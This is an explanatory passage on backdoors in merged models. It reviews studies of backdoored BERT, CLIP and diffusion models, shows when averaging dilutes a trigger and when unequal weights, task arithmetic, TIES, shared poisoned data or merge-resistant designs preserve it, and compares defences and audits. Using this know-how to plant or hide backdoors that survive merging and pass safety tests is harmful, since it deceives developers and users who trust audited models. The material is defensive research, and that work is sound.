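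Researchers could use existing models to test whether the loss barrier between two models predicts how many refusals are lost when they are merged. They would take one aligned model and many donors derived from it, measure the barrier between the aligned model and each donor on ordinary text, and compare it with the refusals lost at the midpoint between their weights. They would also need to record each donor's own refusal rate and its distance from the aligned model, because the barrier would be useful only if it predicted lost refusals better than those two simpler measurements.

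## Merging models when one carries a backdoor

Testing a parent model with harmful requests shows whether it still refuses them, but a parent with a backdoor behaves normally until its trigger appears, so a developer could merge a backdoored model unknowingly. Some researchers have found that merging removes backdoors, and others that it passes them on. Both findings are valid because the outcome depends on the backdoor, the merging weights, and what the other parents learned. In this section, a clean model is one without a backdoor, and a model's mechanism is the set of input attributes it relies on, including any trigger.

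### Averaging a backdoor away

In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) proposed merging as a defence. They fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and planted backdoors by altering 20% of the training examples. They made five backdoored models, each with a different kind of trigger, and averaged them with a clean model. The table gives the attack success rates. The third column is for a plain average of one backdoored model and the clean one, and the fourth is for an average of all six models.

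| Trigger | Backdoored model | With one clean model | All six models | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 59.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| An added sentence | 100% | 34.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| A fixed sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Unusual synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Words typical of one label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

A clean model also mistakenly gives some triggered reviews the attacker's label, so the last column is roughly the lowest rate a merge can reach. The average of all six models came close to that rate for most triggers. The average of only the five backdoored models did nearly as well, because each model is clean with respect to the other four triggers.

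The six-model average also reduced attack success on three other tasks. The mean attack success rate fell from 91.0% to 2.8% for sorting news stories by topic, and from 98.9% to 26.5% for judging whether a passage answers a question. For spotting offensive tweets, it fell only from 96.8% to 50.5%, but even the clean model's rate was 42.4%. Mean accuracy on ordinary inputs never fell by more than 0.6 points.

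Arora and colleagues also took backdoored language models from a backdoor detection competition and merged them with a clean model. The planted text appeared in 98.5% of triggered outputs before the merge and 2% after.

### Dilution as an average of scores

The logistic model used above for refusals also explains why averaging suppresses a backdoor, with a trigger score in place of the refusal score. The trigger works 99.8% of the time on a backdoored model with a score of +6, and almost never on a clean model with a score of −8. Averaging the two models gives a score of −1, at which the trigger works 27% of the time. Averaging the backdoored model with two clean models lowers the score to −3.3 and the success rate to 3%, and with three clean models they fall to −4.5 and about 1%.

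Arora and colleagues saw a similar decline when they averaged the rare-word model with clean models trained on other collections of reviews. The trigger worked 78% to 99.5% of the time with one clean model, 22% to 54% with two and 13.1% with three. The wide range for a single clean model means a developer can't count on one to remove a backdoor.

Testing the backdoored parent also wouldn't show how many clean models must be averaged in to disable the backdoor. As with refusals, very different scores can give almost the same success rate. With a score of +12, the trigger would still work 88% of the time after averaging with one clean model. Longer training may strengthen a backdoor by raising its score, even if the parent's success rate barely changes. When Arora and colleagues averaged a backdoored model trained for nine epochs with a clean one trained for three, the attack still worked 67.3%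 of the time, far more often than in their other combinations of training lengths.

The assumption of a linear score is most plausible when the parents are close together. In *From Parameters to Feature Space*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on how far a blend's features can differ from the same blend of its parents' features. At the midpoint, this limit is k·d²/8, the same form as the limit on the loss barrier, but here k is the largest curvature of the features along the line.

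### What stops the dilution

Unequal merging weights can preserve a backdoor. If the backdoored model in the example makes up 70% of a two-model blend, the score is +1.8 and the trigger works 86% of the time. Task arithmetic can remove the dilution because it adds the parents' changes instead of averaging them. If the base model and all the clean parents score −8, the backdoored parent's change adds 14 and the other parents' changes add nothing. With every λ at 1, the merged model scores +6 regardless of the number of clean parents. With every λ at 0.3, it scores −3.8 and the trigger works about 2% of the time.

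Merging weakens a backdoor less when more than one of the models shares it. In the example, the backdoor succeeds 1% of the time when one of the four merged models has it, but 27% of the time when two do. Developers could unintentionally create models with the same backdoor by fine-tuning on the same poisoned public dataset.

Partners trained on other tasks may also do little to counteract the trigger. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, merged six image classifiers fine-tuned from CLIP. Two backdoored models classified satellite and aerial photographs, and four clean ones recognised digits, cars, house numbers and textures. After plain averaging, the triggers still worked on 93.1% of the photographs for the two backdoored tasks, down from 99.2% before merging. A model trained on house numbers was not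 trained to label satellite photographs, so its score on a triggered one may be only slightly negative. In the logistic example, three partners with scores of −1 would leave the backdoor working 68% of the time.

Another explanation, from Yang and colleagues, is that a backdoor can occupy weights that matter only to the backdoored model's task. Merging methods are designed to preserve such weights because they also hold the model's skill at that task. TIES, for example, averages each weight only over the parents that changed it substantially in the direction chosen for that weight. If the backdoored parent raised a weight by 4 and three others left it alone, a plain average raises it by 1, but TIES raises it by the full 4 before any scaling. In the test with six classifiers, attack success on the two backdoored tasks was 99.4% after merging with TIES, higher than after plain averaging. Arora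 and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods when all the models had learned the same task from the same data, perhaps because training had changed mostly the same weights in each model.

The type of backdoor can matter more than the number of clean models merged with the backdoored one. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) averaged one backdoored image classifier with nine clean ones trained on the same task. After merging, a simple backdoor worked on fewer than 0.3% of images containing the trigger, while a merge-resistant one worked on 27% in CIFAR-100 and 84% in ImageNet100, both 100-class photograph datasets. Researchers have built backdoors that survive merging and others that appear only after it, and the merged model still passes ordinary safety tests.

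### Defences at the time of merging

A developer usually doesn't know which parent has a backdoor, if any, or what the trigger is. Yang and colleagues' method, Defense-Aware Merging (DAM), needs only unlabelled images for each task. It works as follows:

1. Find the weights where the parents' tasks interfere with one another, and mark them with a first mask.
2. For each task, construct a small change to the images that disturbs the merged model's predictions, as a stand-in for the unknown trigger.
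3. Find the weights most sensitive to that change, and mark them with a second mask.
4. Adjust the two masks in turn, then reset all the marked weights to their values in the base model.

The second mask inevitably covers some useful weights, so the method trades accuracy against safety.

Pawlak and colleagues remove the backdoor by subtracting a backdoor vector, which is the weights of a backdoored model minus those of a clean model fine-tuned on the same task. The defender plants a simple backdoor of their own, such as one triggered by a white square, computes its vector and subtracts it during the merge. This can help against an unknown backdoor only if both backdoors change the weights in similar directions.

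Zhu and colleagues train an extra model and blend it into the suspect merge. They first look for directions in the merged model's features that have little bearing on the right label, since a trigger is likely to act through those. They then learn a pattern that activates these directions when added to ordinary pictures. They train the extra model to label pictures correctly with and without the pattern, and also to lower the loss at points between itself and the suspect merge, so the defence doesn't depend on one exact blend. As in the repair along a trained curve, they look for a safe model partway along a path, but here the path is straight.

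The table compares the three defences. For DAM, "before" means the most accurate earlier merging method, and attack success covers only the two backdoored tasks. For subtraction on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet100, the figures are for the more effective of two planted triggers. The last two rows come from a merge of six image classifiers by Zhu and colleagues.

| Defence | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
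|---|---|---|
| DAM | 70.8% → 64.5% | 85.9% → 85.2% |
| Subtraction, CIFAR-100 | 27.3% → 16.6% | 89.7% → 89.6% |
| Subtraction, ImageNet100 | 84.0% → 65.3% | 85.9% → 85.6% |
| Subtraction, six tasks | 98.4% → 64.2% | 63.6% → 42.9% |
| Extra model, six tasks | 98.4% → 0.5% | 63.6% → 58.7% |

DAM and subtraction weaken these backdoors but don't remove them. In the DAM test, clean models would give the attacker's label to about 33% of the triggered images, so DAM removed only about a sixth of the attack success above that level. DAM did better when each backdoored model had a clean partner for the same task. Attack success across all six tasks was then 24.5%, about the same as for clean models.

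The extra model is much more effective, and it held attack success to 2.4% against attackers who knew about the defence. But accuracy fell unevenly across datasets, which the average in the table does not show. On one set of satellite photographs, it fell from 62.2% to 45.7%.

### Merging image generators

*DiffSafeMerge* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. A backdoored generator produces a picture chosen by the attacker when the starting noise contains the trigger. The researchers made 14 merges by averaging pairs of generators in which one or both had a backdoor. Plain averaging removed the backdoor completely in ten merges, and in another the backdoor worked 0.2% of the time. In the remaining three, which all involved an attack designed to survive merging, it still worked 48% to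 100% of the time.

Their defence estimates how risky each block of each parent model is. It removes the block's contribution from trial merges at several merging ratios and compares the effect on ordinary noise with the effect on distorted noise. It treats a block as suspicious if distortion amplifies this effect in much the same direction at every ratio, unless removing the block would harm ordinary denoising. It then moves suspicious blocks towards a trusted base model, using the strongest correction that raises the loss on clean images by no more than 2%.

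With this defence, no triggered output matched the attacker's picture in any of the 14 merges. The effect on image quality varied. The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated pictures look more like real ones. In one merge of face generators, the distance rose from 248 with plain averaging to 340 with the defence, while in another it fell from 93 to 64.

The risk scores may not explain why the method removes the backdoor. In one of the merges used to develop it, Zhang and colleagues also tried shrinking randomly chosen blocks, shrinking every parent's contribution equally, and using the base model alone. Each of these removed the backdoor too, and the last two gave slightly better pictures than the full method. Removing the backdoor may therefore depend on moving far enough towards a trusted base. That is a poor solution for a developer who wants the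 parents' new skills, which the base model lacks.

### Auditing the merged model

An auditor can't clear a merged model by checking its parent models one at a time, even if the checks are thorough. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the house-number classifier had no backdoor, and the trigger produced the attacker's label on 36% of its images. After plain averaging with the other five models, the trigger produced that label on 73% of images for the same task. The backdoors had spread to a task whose own parent didn't have one. Checking the parents can also raise a false alarm, since most of the merged image generators no longer responded to the trigger.

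A smooth low-loss path between the parents doesn't show that the merged model is free of the backdoor either. Pawlak and colleagues moved a classifier in a straight line from its clean weights to its backdoored ones. Accuracy stayed flat along the line, while attack success rose sharply. The two ends have different mechanisms, since only one relies on the trigger, but testing on ordinary images doesn't reveal the difference. A merge is usable only if the barrier is low, so nearly every merged model that someone wants to release will already have passed the connectivity test.

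The auditor therefore has to test the merged model with the exact merging weights that the developer plans to use. Small changes in those weights can greatly change how often the backdoor works. In the development case that Zhang and colleagues examined, the backdoor worked every time when they applied half of their correction, 0.7% of the time at three quarters and never at full strength. If the developer later adjusts the weights to improve a benchmark score, the earlier test result no longer applies.

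Any trigger found in a parent is worth testing on the merged model, on every task and not just the one that parent learned. The auditor should run the same inputs through a merge of clean models, because even a clean model can give the attacker's label. The clean BERT model did so for 41% of the reviews with one kind of trigger. If the trigger is unknown, the auditor can compare the merged model with its base, as in model diffing. But the difference includes the changes from every parent, so one parent's backdoor will probably leave a fainter trace than it did in that parent alone.
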